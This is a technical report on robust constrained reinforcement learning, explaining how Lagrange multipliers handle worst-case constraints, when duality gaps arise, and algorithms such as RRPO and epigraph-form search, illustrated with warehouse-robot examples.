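# Solving worst-case reinforcement learning with Lagrange multipliers when the constraint is hard to check

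## How a worst-case objective becomes a constraint with a multiplier

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the controller of a robot, learns from rewards which actions to take. The usual aim is a high average reward in one fixed environment. Under a worst-case objective, the agent must do well in the most damaging of a set of conditions, which may include different physics, attacks on the agent's sensors, partners or reward functions. Researchers often rewrite such an objective as a constrained problem, in which they maximise one quantity while keeping another above a floor. They then replace the constraint with a penalty and raise the penalty's weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, for as long as the agent violates the constraint.

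The method requires checking at every step whether the current behaviour satisfies the constraint. When the constraint is itself about a worst case, this check can require a hard search.

### Policies, returns and an adversary

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

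Suppose a robot must carry one parcel across a warehouse by the left or right aisle. One aisle is wet from mopping, but the robot cannot tell which. It earns a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel and 0 for dropping it. The left aisle is smooth, so the robot always delivers the parcel when that aisle is dry but only 20% of the time when it is wet. The right aisle is cluttered, so the robot succeeds there 60% of the time when it is dry and 40% when it is wet.

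| Expected return | Left aisle wet | Right aisle wet |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 2 | 10 |
| Robot goes right | 6 | 4 |

If the robot goes left with probability x, its return is 6 − 4x with the left aisle wet and 4 + 6x with the right aisle wet. These two environments form the uncertainty set, and the worst-case return is the lower of the two returns. A robot that always goes the same way can guarantee at most 4, but one that goes left with probability 0.2 guarantees 5.2 because its return is the same in both environments.

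In practice, uncertainty sets usually come from data. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the typical construction, which estimates the transition probabilities from a log of past transitions and then includes every set of probabilities within some distance of the estimate. The paper treats the resulting problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the environment. If the set contains the true environment with probability 95%, the guaranteed return also holds with probability at least 95%.

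In a rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities of each state and action independently. This makes computation easier but the guarantee more pessimistic. The warehouse set is not rectangular, because wetting one aisle keeps the other dry. Making it rectangular would allow both aisles to be wet at once, and the robot's best guarantee would fall from 5.2 to 4.

One more object does most of the mathematical work. The occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits state s and takes action a there. The return is a weighted sum of these frequencies:

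J(π) = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

For an occupancy measure μ, the discounted time spent in each state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. Any non-negative μ that satisfies these balance equations is the occupancy measure of some policy, and dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's action probabilities.

### Three places to put the multiplier

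**On the guarantee in each environment.** Write Jᵢ(π) for the return in environment i. Instead of maximising a minimum directly, introduce a guaranteed level t and push it up:

maximise t over π and t, subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ t for every i.

The Lagrangian, with one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per environment, is

L = t + Σᵢ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − t) = t (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ) + Σᵢ λᵢ Jᵢ(π).

Because t can now take any value, L can be made arbitrarily large by raising t if the multipliers sum to less than one, or by lowering it if they sum to more. Only multipliers that sum to exactly one give a finite bound, and for those t cancels, leaving L = Σᵢ λᵢ Jᵢ(π). This is the expected return when the adversary picks environment i with probability λᵢ. In the warehouse, the multipliers are 0.6 for a wet left aisle and 0.4 for a wet right one, which gives the robot an expected return of 5.2 in either aisle.

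Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, carry out this derivation for several reward functions that share the same transitions, with the aim of fairness between objectives. They also show that solving the multiplier problem can give the correct worst-case value without giving the right policy. In their one-state example, the first action earns 3 on one objective and 0 on the other, the second earns the reverse, and the third earns 1 on both. The multiplier problem returns the correct worst-case value, 3/(2(1 − γ)), with equal weights on the two objectives. But a policy that maximises the weighted reward may take the first action every time, which makes its worst-case return 0. The right policy chooses between the first two actions at random with equal probability. Park and colleagues recover it by adding a small entropy bonus,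 which rewards randomness, so that the weights determine a single policy.

**On a floor under the worst case.** A designer may care mostly about the nominal environment, the reference one without an adversary, and want only insurance against the others:

maximise J(π) subject to worst-case return ≥ d.

With g(π) = d − (worst-case return), the constraint is g(π) ≤ 0 and the Lagrangian is J(π) − λ g(π). Suppose the nominal case is that the cleaner mops the right aisle, and set d = 4. The robot can then go left up to half the time, for a nominal return of 7. Raising the required worst-case return d to 5 lowers that limit to a quarter of the time and the nominal return to 5.5. The nominal return falls by 1.5 when d rises by 1, and this rate of 1.5 is the optimal multiplier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation.

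Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, study a more demanding version, the robust constrained problem, in which both the objective and the constraint are worst cases. The environment that is worst for the objective may not be the worst for the constraint, so each requires its own search.

**On the adversary's budget.** Here the constraint binds the other player. Let D(P, P₀) measure how far the adversary moves the environment P from the nominal P₀, and let ρ be the most it may spend. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, consider

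min over all P of [ return in P + β (D(P, P₀) − ρ) ].

The adversary may now choose any P, but it incurs a penalty that grows with distance. For any P within budget, the second term is zero or negative, so every β gives a lower bound on the true worst-case return. When the adversary's problem is convex and its budget is greater than zero, the best β makes this bound exact. The agent can maximise over π and β together, whereas the multipliers in the two conversions above are chosen to minimise the agent's objective.

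The gain is clearest for uncertain rewards. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, solve the adversary's problem in closed form for budgets on the size of a change. Let the adversary add u(s, a) to the rewards, with the ordinary Euclidean length of u at most ρ. The return changes by Σ μ(s, a) u(s, a), the most damaging u points directly against μ, and the worst-case return is

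J(π) − ρ ‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ is the length of the occupancy measure.

The search over adversaries is replaced by a penalty on policies that concentrate their visits in a few places, much like the regularisers that practitioners add to keep a policy random. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that regularised problems of this kind are special cases of problems with uncertain rewards. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives the set of reward changes that a given regulariser guards against, which depends on the regulariser's strength. For uncertain transitions, the common choice is a budget in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance between probability distributions. This report gives the multiplier form of that budget later, with the rectangular sets.

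### The primal-dual loop

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the algorithm learns it alongside the policy. For the problem with a floor, one round goes as follows.

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy on the Lagrangian J(π) − λ g(π).
2. Measure g(π) for the new policy.
3. Replace λ by λ + η g(π), where η is a step size, or by zero if the result is negative.
4. Return to the first step.

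When g concerns the expected total of a second reward in the nominal environment, the policy step is ordinary reinforcement learning on the first reward plus λ times the second. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) analyses the version that trains the policy nearly to its optimum before each change of λ. Most practical systems instead take one small policy step per round.

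In the warehouse robot example, suppose λ starts at 0, with η = 0.2 and d = 4. The robot goes left every time, so its worst-case return is 2, the violation is 2, and λ rises by 0.4. The same happens at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. At λ = 1.6 the penalty is large enough that the best response is to go left only a fifth of the time, for a worst-case return of 5.2. The constraint now has slack, so λ drops to 1.36, and the robot goes back to going left every time. The loop never settles on the correct even split, but keeps switching between these two policies. Only their average is the even split, with the robot always going left in 37.5% of rounds and going left a fifth of the time in the other 62.5%.

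*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a method that takes one gradient step on the policy and one on the multiplier in each round. For policies stored as a table, with exact gradients and rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that the shortfall in return, averaged over T rounds, is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T). The average constraint violation shrinks at the same 1/√T rate. Neither bound depends on the number of states or actions, but the constants are large. At γ = 0.9, where no return can exceed 10, the bound guarantees an average shortfall below 1 only after 490,000 rounds.

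Meeting the constraint on average is little help if half the rounds violate it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace the swings to the multiplier update, which adds up past violations. This is integral control, and it overshoots because the total stays high after the violation has ended. They add terms for the current violation and its rate of change, but the problem persists in later work. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more elaborate controller that estimates and cancels disturbances. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the swings get worse when a neural network supplies a separate multiplier for every state.

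### Why an ordinary constraint leaves no gap

For any λ ≥ 0, let q(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. A feasible policy has g(π) ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, and q(λ) is never below the best feasible return. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest value of q(λ) and the best feasible return. In the warehouse, q(λ) is 10 − 2λ up to λ = 1.5 and 5.2 + 1.2λ beyond it. Its lowest value is 7, which is also the best feasible return, so the gap is zero. A zero gap is called strong duality. Without it, the loop can find the ideal multiplier and still have a target value that no feasible policy achieves.

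Slater's condition is the usual entry requirement: some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare. Going left a fifth of the time clears the floor of 4 by 1.2, so the robot meets it. The condition also keeps the multiplier finite. Ding and colleagues prove that with a margin of ξ the optimal multiplier is at most

(best feasible return − return of the policy with the margin) / ξ.

For the robot, the bound is (7 − 5.2)/1.2 = 1.5, which happens to equal the exact value. A small margin makes the bound large, so an algorithm may have to search a wide range of penalties.

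A zero duality gap is surprising in reinforcement learning because the return is not a concave function of the policy. In a corridor with two junctions, the robot must turn left at both to deliver, and it reaches the second only by turning left at the first. A policy that always turns left always delivers, and one that always turns right never does. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction and delivers a quarter of the time, which is less than the two policies' average of one half.

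Averaging their occupancy measures works better. Half the total flow turns left at the first junction, and all the flow that reaches the second junction turns left there. The matching policy delivers half the time, midway between the two. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set, so any blend of two achievable measures is also achievable. Paternain and colleagues build their proof on this fact. If the occupancy measures of the best policy for a strict constraint and the best policy for a lenient one are blended, some policy earns the blended return under the blended constraint. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of how strict the constraint is, and with bounded rewards and Slater's condition, a standard theorem of convex analysis shows that the gap is zero.

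They also tested the loop on a grid where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, and the constraint required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. With an exact solver for the policy step, the gap fell to effectively zero. With a single gradient step per round, it shrank more slowly towards a range around zero. In both cases the agent learned to take the longer, safe bridge. Coarser policies, which had to treat neighbouring squares alike, left a larger gap.

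*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from strong duality that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from finding the multipliers, which is fairly simple. That is fair when a few runs of the policy reveal the constraint's value. It does not carry over to an adversary who changes the transitions, because each environment then has its own balance equations and its own set of achievable measures. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a two-state problem with a duality gap, which the next section discusses.

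### A constrained problem is also a robust one

The translation runs in the other direction as well. Liu and colleagues start from an ordinary constrained problem, which they state in terms of costs. For returns, their result says that under Slater's condition the constrained problem is equivalent to

maximise over π the minimum over λ in Λ of [ J(π) − Σₖ λₖ gₖ(π) ],

where Λ is any convex, closed and bounded set of non-negative multipliers that contains an optimal one. Each λ in Λ defines a different reward function, so the agent faces an adversary who picks the reward. A safety limit and an uncertain reward turn out to be the same kind of mathematical object.

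Liu and colleagues prove that the two problems have the same optimal value, but this does not guarantee that they have the same optimal policies. In the warehouse example, if Λ runs from 0 to 1.5, going left every time scores 10 − 1.5 × 2 = 7. This ties with the correct even split, even though it breaks the floor by 2, because the largest penalty only cancels the gain from violating the floor. Extending Λ to 3 lowers the score for always going left to 4 and leaves the even split as the only optimal policy. Ding and colleagues give a general version of this safeguard. If the penalty weight is at least twice the optimal multiplier, a policy whose penalised score is within δ of the optimum can violate the constraint by at most 2δ divided by that weight.

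### When the constraint is hard to measure

The loop works fairly well even when the policy step is inexact. In the analysis by Paternain and colleagues, a policy that falls δ short of the best Lagrangian value adds only δ to the final error bound. However, the loop does not correct a persistent error in g(π). The multiplier stops moving when the *measured* violation averages zero, so if the measurement is too favourable by some amount, the finished policy violates the constraint by that amount. Three different things can cause measurement errors.

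**Checking the constraint can require a search over adversaries.** A worst-case constraint must hold in every environment, but running the policy once gives its return in only one. Grand-Clément presents a proof that checking the constraint can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm handles every large instance in reasonable time. This is true even when the agent makes no decisions. In the proof, a walker moves along the edges of a graph and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary tries to keep the walker away from the start by setting the transition probabilities, but the probabilities leading into each point must also sum to one. With n points, the average time between visits to the start is therefore at most n steps, and the discounted return is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary can reach this minimum only if the graph contains a closed tour that visits every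 point exactly once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

Rectangular sets avoid this difficulty because the adversary's search becomes a Markov decision process. Even so, every round requires a new evaluation. Ganguly and colleagues timed an earlier method that depends on many such evaluations, and on one test problem it took 191 seconds at γ = 0.9 and 290 seconds at γ = 0.995. Stopping the search early saves time, but any environment in the set gives a return at least as high as the worst one, so an incomplete search overestimates the policy's worst-case return and keeps the multiplier too low.

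**The constraint can depend on data that the policy has not generated.** If a robot has only ever gone right, its log contains nothing about slipping in the left aisle, and no amount of computation on the log will supply it. The direct solution is to run every new policy and measure, but those runs may cause the harm that the constraint was supposed to prevent. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) summarizes the trade-off among Lagrangian methods: those that learn only from fresh runs update more stably but need more samples, while those that reuse old data need fewer samples but have biased value estimates.

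**An estimate can go stale as the policy moves.** An exact identity, which Ding and colleagues use in their proofs, relates a new policy π′ to an old policy π:

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s, a) over the states and actions that π′ visits.

Here A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better action a is in state s than the old policy's usual behaviour. The old policy's data is enough to estimate A, but the average is over states that the new policy visits, and those are unknown until it runs. Using the old policy's states instead gives a surrogate that is easy to compute. It is accurate while the two policies behave alike and gets less accurate as they diverge.

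Adversaries become outdated in the same way. Suppose the floor is 5 and the robot always goes left. A search correctly finds that its worst case is a wet left aisle. The robot then switches to always going right, but the algorithm reuses the old adversary. With the left aisle wet, the new policy returns 6, which is above the floor. Its true worst case is now a wet right aisle, where it returns 4. The measured violation is −1 when the real one is +1, so the loop lowers the multiplier when it should raise it.

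## A two-state problem in which the multiplier method gives the wrong answer

In a robust constrained problem, where the objective and the constraint are both worst-case values, the multiplier method can fail even when every measurement is exact. Ma, Chen, Zhou and Huang (2025) prove this in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, using a problem small enough to check by hand. Its uncertainty set is rectangular, so finding each worst case takes no search. One policy strictly satisfies the constraint, so Slater's condition holds, but the duality gap is still greater than zero.

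### Two guarantees, two environments

Ma and colleagues describe the problem with abstract states and actions, which can be illustrated by a warehouse robot with a charging dock. The robot starts at work. At each step there, it either keeps working or tries to dock. An attempt to dock fails with probability p, leaving the robot at work. If the attempt succeeds, the robot spends one step in the dock and then returns to work. Each step at work gives a reward of 1, and each step in the dock counts as 1 toward the constraint. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Only p is uncertain, and it can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

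A policy here is a single number x, the probability that a working robot tries to dock. Let y = x(1 − p) be the probability that it tries and succeeds. The balance equations then give

discounted time at work = 4/(2 + y), and discounted time in the dock = 2y/(2 + y).

These always add up to 2, because the robot is always in one place or the other and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

The worst environment for work is p = 0.25, where docking attempts usually succeed and keep taking the robot off the job. The worst environment for charging is p = 0.75, where they usually fail. So the two guarantees are

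worst-case work V₀ = 4/(2 + 0.75x), and worst-case charging v = 0.5x/(2 + 0.25x).

Even a robot that tries to dock at every opportunity can guarantee a charging value of only 2/9, or about 0.222. Suppose the designer requires at least 0.1. The best policy that meets this requirement tries to dock with probability 8/19, or about 0.421, and guarantees a work value of 1.727.

### Why the trade-off curve bends the wrong way

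If the designer knew that p was exactly 0.5, work would equal 2 minus charging for every policy, so the trade-off would be a straight line. At λ = 1, every policy would have a Lagrangian of 1.9, which is also the best feasible return, so the gap would be zero. The gap would also be zero for any other known p at which some policy can meet the floor.

Uncertainty bends the line. Eliminating x from the two worst-case formulas gives

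V₀ = (2 − v)/(1 + v), for v between 0 and 2/9.

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Guaranteed work falls by 3 units per unit of guaranteed charging at the start of the curve, and by about 2 at the end. The curve flattens because docking attempts have diminishing effects, and these diminish faster where attempts usually succeed. A robot already in the dock makes no further attempts. The designer counts lost work in the environment where attempts usually succeed and gained charging in the one where they usually fail, so the loss levels off sooner than the gain. When both quantities come from the same environment, they level off together and the line stays straight.

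The proof of strong duality for ordinary constraints requires a concave curve (a straight line counts), on which each extra unit of the constraint lowers the objective by at least as much as the one before. This curve is not concave, so the proof does not apply to it.

In an ordinary problem, the weighted sum of two returns is itself the return of a combined reward. With uncertainty this is no longer true, because each return is computed in its own worst environment. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) had already identified this weakness in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They had expected the duality gap to be zero, but found an example in which the occupancy measures that policies produce in their worst environments do not form a convex set. The usual proof of a zero gap therefore does not apply, but this does not show that a gap exists. The two-state problem is an example in which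 one does exist.

### No multiplier selects the right policy

The Lagrangian, V₀ + λ(v − 0.1), adds a straight line to a curve that bends upwards, so for any λ its highest point is at one end. The best response is never to dock if λ is below 27/11 (about 2.455), and to try docking at every step if λ is above that. At exactly 27/11, the two policies are equally good.

| Policy | Chance of trying to dock | Worst-case work | Worst-case charging | Lagrangian at λ = 27/11 |
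|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries to dock | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.755 |
| Best feasible policy | 0.421 | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Always tries to dock | 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.755 |

The lowest value of q(λ), the best Lagrangian bound, is therefore 1.755. The duality gap is 0.027, or 1.6% of the best feasible return. A designer might accept a policy that fell short by that little, but the method doesn't return one. Of the two policies it returns, one never charges, and the other charges more than twice as much as required and gives up 16% of the achievable work.

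Choosing a different multiplier does not help. At the best feasible policy, the exchange rate between work and charging is 3/1.1², or about 2.48. Setting λ to that value makes the Lagrangian flat at this policy, as the textbook condition for an optimum requires. But the flat point is a minimum, so every other policy scores higher, and gradient ascent from a nearby policy moves away from it.

The bound on the optimal multiplier from Ding and colleagues also fails, because its proof uses strong duality. It gives (1.727 − 1.455)/0.122, or about 2.23, which is less than the true optimal multiplier of 2.455. Wang and colleagues prove a much looser bound for the robust case, which comes to about 33 here. Their primal-dual method works on the Lagrangian bound, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point, which further gradient steps would leave unchanged. They also prove that the resulting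 policy is feasible, but not that it is the best feasible one.

### An error in the published numbers

Ma and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the same γ and range for p, but they set the constraint's threshold at 1. No policy can meet it, since the most any policy can guarantee is 2/9. Their formula for the best feasible policy would require the robot to try to dock with probability 8.

The impossible threshold also explains why the reported gap has the wrong sign. The paper defines the gap as the best feasible return minus the best Lagrangian bound, and reports 21/22. By weak duality, the Lagrangian bound can never be lower than the best feasible return, so this gap can never be positive. The formulas give 0.5 for the first quantity and −5/11 for the second, but neither number describes a policy that exists. With a threshold of 1, the Lagrangian bound falls without limit as λ grows,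 which indicates that the problem has no feasible policy.

The theorem still holds but needs a sign change, the only correction required, so that the gap is the Lagrangian bound minus the best feasible return. With a threshold of 0.1, the same formulas give a best feasible return of 1.727 and a Lagrangian bound of 1.755. Any other threshold strictly between 0 and 2/9 also leaves a gap.

### Drawing a policy at random closes the gap

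Because the two extreme policies tie, one possible repair is to choose between them at random. Before each episode, the robot picks "never dock" with probability 0.55 or "always try to dock" with probability 0.45, and follows that policy until the episode ends. Its average worst-case charging is then 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, which meets the floor. Its average worst-case work is 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, which equals the Lagrangian bound.

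The primal-dual loop switches between the two extremes, as it did in the warehouse, and arrives at the same proportions. Never docking falls short of the floor by 0.1 and always trying to dock exceeds it by 0.122, so the average meets the floor when the robot uses the never-dock policy in about 55% of rounds.

Tossing a coin once per episode beats tossing one at every step here. This never happens in an ordinary constrained problem, because some single policy has the same occupancy measure as the draw. Here too, a single policy can match the draw in any one environment, but the matching policy differs between environments. With the draw, the robot charges as much as one that tries to dock with probability 0.421 at every step if attempts usually fail, and works as much as one that tries with probability 0.373 if they usually succeed. No single probability does both. A robot that tried with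 probability 0.45 at every step would meet the floor, but its worst-case work value would be only 1.711.

With this repair, the constraint holds only on average over the draw. In 55% of episodes the robot runs a policy that never charges in any environment, and in the rest it charges far more than it needs to. The best single policy also meets its floor only on average, since docking attempts can fail, but it gives the robot a new chance at every working step, whereas an unlucky draw lasts the whole episode. The draw is an improvement if the floor is a quota that a large fleet shares, but it is useless if each robot's battery must last through its own shift.

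Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* that the repair works in general. Their policies are deterministic, with one fixed action per state, and the agent draws one at the start of each episode. They define the draw's worst-case return as the average of the policies' worst-case returns, weighted by the drawing probabilities. This makes the return linear in those probabilities, and strong duality then follows from Slater's condition. The docking problem has only two deterministic policies. The only feasible one has a worst-case work value of 1.455, and allowing draws raises the best feasible value to 1.755.

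The definition lets the adversary choose a new environment after seeing which policy the agent has drawn, so the adversary can do at least as much damage as one who must commit before the draw. But the constraint is lenient, because surplus charging under one policy makes up for a violation under another. Ma and colleagues object that this definition changes the problem, and they keep to the usual one, in which a single policy may randomise at every step. The two theorems do not contradict each other, since they are about different sets of policies.

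Even with strong duality, the problem is not easy to solve, because the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues still needs the best policy for each λ. Reinforcement-learning methods usually find such a policy by repeatedly choosing, in each state, the action with the highest estimated future return. Zhang and colleagues prove that no update rule of this kind can work in general for a weighted sum of worst-case returns.

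They find an exception, in which the adversary can replace the intended next state with any other state, with probability β at each step. They also assume a fail state that the agent can never leave and where it earns nothing, either in reward or toward any constraint. The adversary then always sends the agent there, because that is worst for the reward and for every constraint. Since the same environment is worst for all of them, the problem becomes an ordinary constrained one with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − β). The straight line returns, and even single policies have no duality gap.

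Zhang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated racing car with one constraint against driving slowly and another against driving near the edge of the track. Training took 25 rounds. When they reduced the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.925 or 0.90, the car satisfied the constraints under larger changes to engine power, inertia, braking and steering. They treat these as hard constraints but measured them on the average of the 25 policies, which can satisfy the constraints even if some of the policies violate them.

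### An algorithm without a multiplier

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), uses no multiplier and never adds the objective and the constraints together. It tries to raise a floor d₀ on the worst-case objective, while each constraint i has a fixed floor dᵢ. In each round it estimates all the worst-case returns of the current policy and applies one of three rules, with a small tolerance δ.

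1. If every worst-case return is within δ of its floor or above it, RRPO records the policy as a candidate and sets d₀ to the policy's worst-case objective.
2. If a constraint is more than δ below its floor, RRPO takes a policy step that improves that constraint and ignores everything else.
3. If only the objective is more than δ below d₀, RRPO takes a step that improves the objective alone.

RRPO returns the best candidate at the end. A policy step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η Q(s, a)/(1 − γ)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here η is the step size, and Q(s, a) is the worst-case return after taking action a in state s, for the quantity RRPO is improving.

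In the docking problem, the second rule would raise the chance of trying to dock from near zero until guaranteed charging came within δ of 0.1. The resulting policy would be close to the correct policy, which no multiplier can select. With several constraints, steps taken to satisfy one can undo steps taken to satisfy another.

The first rule is flawed as printed because it changes d₀ but not the policy. If the estimates are exact, the next round finds the same policy at the same floor and repeats the update, so the search never gets past the first candidate. To work, the rule must also take a step on the objective there or set d₀ slightly above the measured value. CRPO, an earlier method on which RRPO builds, takes a step on the objective whenever the constraints hold. However, it swings back and forth near the edge of the feasible set and returns a policy picked at random from those it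 has visited.

RRPO drops the multiplier but must still check the constraint. Each round requires a worst-case estimate of the objective and of every constraint. Ma and colleagues take these estimates from existing methods for rectangular sets.

The main experiment uses a grid of four rows and six columns. The agent earns 1 for reaching the target, loses 1 for landing on a brown block, and loses 0.1 for any other move. The constraint is that the expected discounted number of collisions with blocks or the outer wall must stay below 0.2. Every move goes where the agent intends during training, but each move slips with probability 0.2 during testing. RRPO learned a longer route away from the blocks, while CRPO learned the shortest route, which risks breaking the constraint when moves slip.

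Because CRPO trained without an adversary, this comparison shows the value of planning for the worst case but not the value of dropping the multiplier. The same is true of a second test, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill without going too fast. Both methods learned feasible policies under normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less often when gravity was 20% stronger. Ma and colleagues chose the size of the uncertainty set by hand from five values. Larger sets made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave much like a policy trained without an adversary.

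A third experiment does compare RRPO with a multiplier method. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a limit on energy use, RRPO scored higher than the robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues while staying within the limit. A robust method with no constraint scored highest but broke the limit. Each result averages three runs. Nobody measured the duality gap on this task, so RRPO's lead could also come from how each method was tuned or from the oscillations that multipliers often cause.

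### What the corrected guarantee allows

The first submission of the paper stated that RRPO's error shrinks to zero with more rounds. Discussion on the public review site OpenReview exposed a mistake in one of the lemmas, which bounded the advantage function incorrectly where it is negative. The corrected theorem has an extra term. After T rounds, the returned policy falls short of the best feasible one by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T, plus

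4ℓc/(1 − γ)².

Here c is the size of the uncertainty set, meaning the largest difference between the transition probabilities of any two environments in it, and ℓ measures how strongly such differences affect which states the agent visits. More training does not reduce this term. The tolerance δ must also exceed this term, so the returned policy may violate its constraints by a similar amount.

At γ = 0.99, the value in the grid test, the term equals 40,000ℓc. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed 100, and the bound is informative only if ℓc is below 0.0025. The theorem also assumes that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum probability in that policy's worst environment. The docking problem, Ma and colleagues' own counterexample, breaks this assumption because a robot that never tries to dock never visits the dock. The guarantee does not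 cover the problem without a change to the setup, and Ma and colleagues suggest starting episodes in random states.

They also acknowledge that an algorithm trained only in the nominal environment, such as CRPO, should have an error bound with the same kind of constant term. The argument for using RRPO over a method that ignores the adversary therefore depends on the experiments.

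## An algorithm that replaced the multiplier with a search, and the error in its proof

In the docking problem, no multiplier selects the best policy. Even with the right multiplier, the algorithm that improves the policy can stop too early. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proved this in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) and proposed searching over target values instead of multipliers. They presented their algorithm as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained problem, but later acknowledged an error in the proof of this guarantee. In April 2026, a follow-up paper showed that no fast algorithm can have such a guarantee unless P = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms exist for a large class of problems that most researchers believe have none.

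Both papers minimise costs instead of maximising returns, so lower numbers are better and each constraint is a ceiling on a cost.

### Gradients that cancel at a bad policy

Policy-gradient methods change the action probabilities in small steps, in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. On a robust Lagrangian, that direction combines the gradient of the objective in its worst-case environment with λ times the gradient of the constraint in its own worst-case environment.

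Kitamura and colleagues built a small problem in which the two cancel. Most of the action takes place in two states, A and B.

- In A, action 1 adds 0 to the objective cost and 1 to the constraint cost. Action 2 does the reverse. Both lead to B.
- In B, either action adds 1 to both costs. In environment 1, action 1 leads back to A and action 2 stays in B. In environment 2, the agent can never leave B.

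Two more states, where the agent's choices have no effect, make environment 1 worse for the objective and environment 2 worse for the constraint.

Suppose λ = 1 and the policy always chooses action 2. Switching to action 1 only in A lowers the objective cost by 1 and raises the constraint cost by 1, so the Lagrangian stays the same. Switching only in B returns the agent to A in environment 1, where action 2 still costs 1, so the Lagrangian again stays the same. Switching in both states helps because the agent keeps returning to A in environment 1 and no longer incurs an objective cost there. With γ = 0.9, this lowers the Lagrangian by 2.25, on a scale where neither cost can exceed 10. But the gain requires both changes at once, so the gradient at the original policy doesn't show it.

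An ordinary constrained problem has no such trap. If environment 1 applied to both costs, switching in B alone would immediately lower their total, which is 1 per step in A and 2 in B. More generally, when both costs share an environment, the Lagrangian is a single cost in that environment, and gradient descent has no bad stopping points if every state has some chance of being the starting state.

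Adjusting the costs slightly in favour of action 2, by an amount δ, turns the flat point into a strict local minimum, so every small change makes the Lagrangian worse. The published proof uses δ = γ/4, which gives a third of the gap the theorem states. Using δ = γ/12 gives the full gap, about 1.69 at γ = 0.9. Kitamura and colleagues also prove that 1 is the optimal multiplier for some constraint threshold, so a primal-dual method could reach exactly the right multiplier and still keep a bad policy.

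### A target in place of a multiplier

Their alternative is the epigraph form, a standard device in optimisation. Pick a target b₀ for the objective cost and treat it as one more ceiling. With J₀ as the worst-case objective cost and J₁ to J_N as the worst-case constraint costs, solve

minimise over π the largest of J₀(π) − b₀, J₁(π) − b₁, …, J_N(π) − b_N.

If the result is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and every constraint, so the target can be lowered. If it is positive, the target is too low. The right target is the lowest one that some policy can meet, and bisection finds it by halving the range of candidates each time.

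In the docking problem, this search finds the policy that no multiplier selects. The problem uses returns instead of costs, so each step checks whether some policy can guarantee a work value of t and a charging value of 0.1. Work lies between 0 and 2, so the search starts at t = 1. That is achievable, and so is 1.5. At 1.75, the best compromise falls 0.0065 short of both targets, so the search drops to 1.625. It then tries 1.6875, 1.719 and 1.734, of which only the last is unachievable, and converges to the correct value of 1.727.

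EpiRC-PGS runs a separate inner loop of gradient steps for each target. At each step, it estimates the worst case of every cost, finds the cost that exceeds its ceiling by the most, and uses only that cost's gradient. Kitamura and colleagues argued that this avoids the conflict because the algorithm never adds two gradients together. RRPO also improves one quantity at a time.

They claimed that the algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after a number of worst-case evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even as claimed, the guarantee was far from practical. For a finite set of environments, their bound on the computation grows with the fourteenth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is a factor of 10¹⁴ at γ = 0.9.

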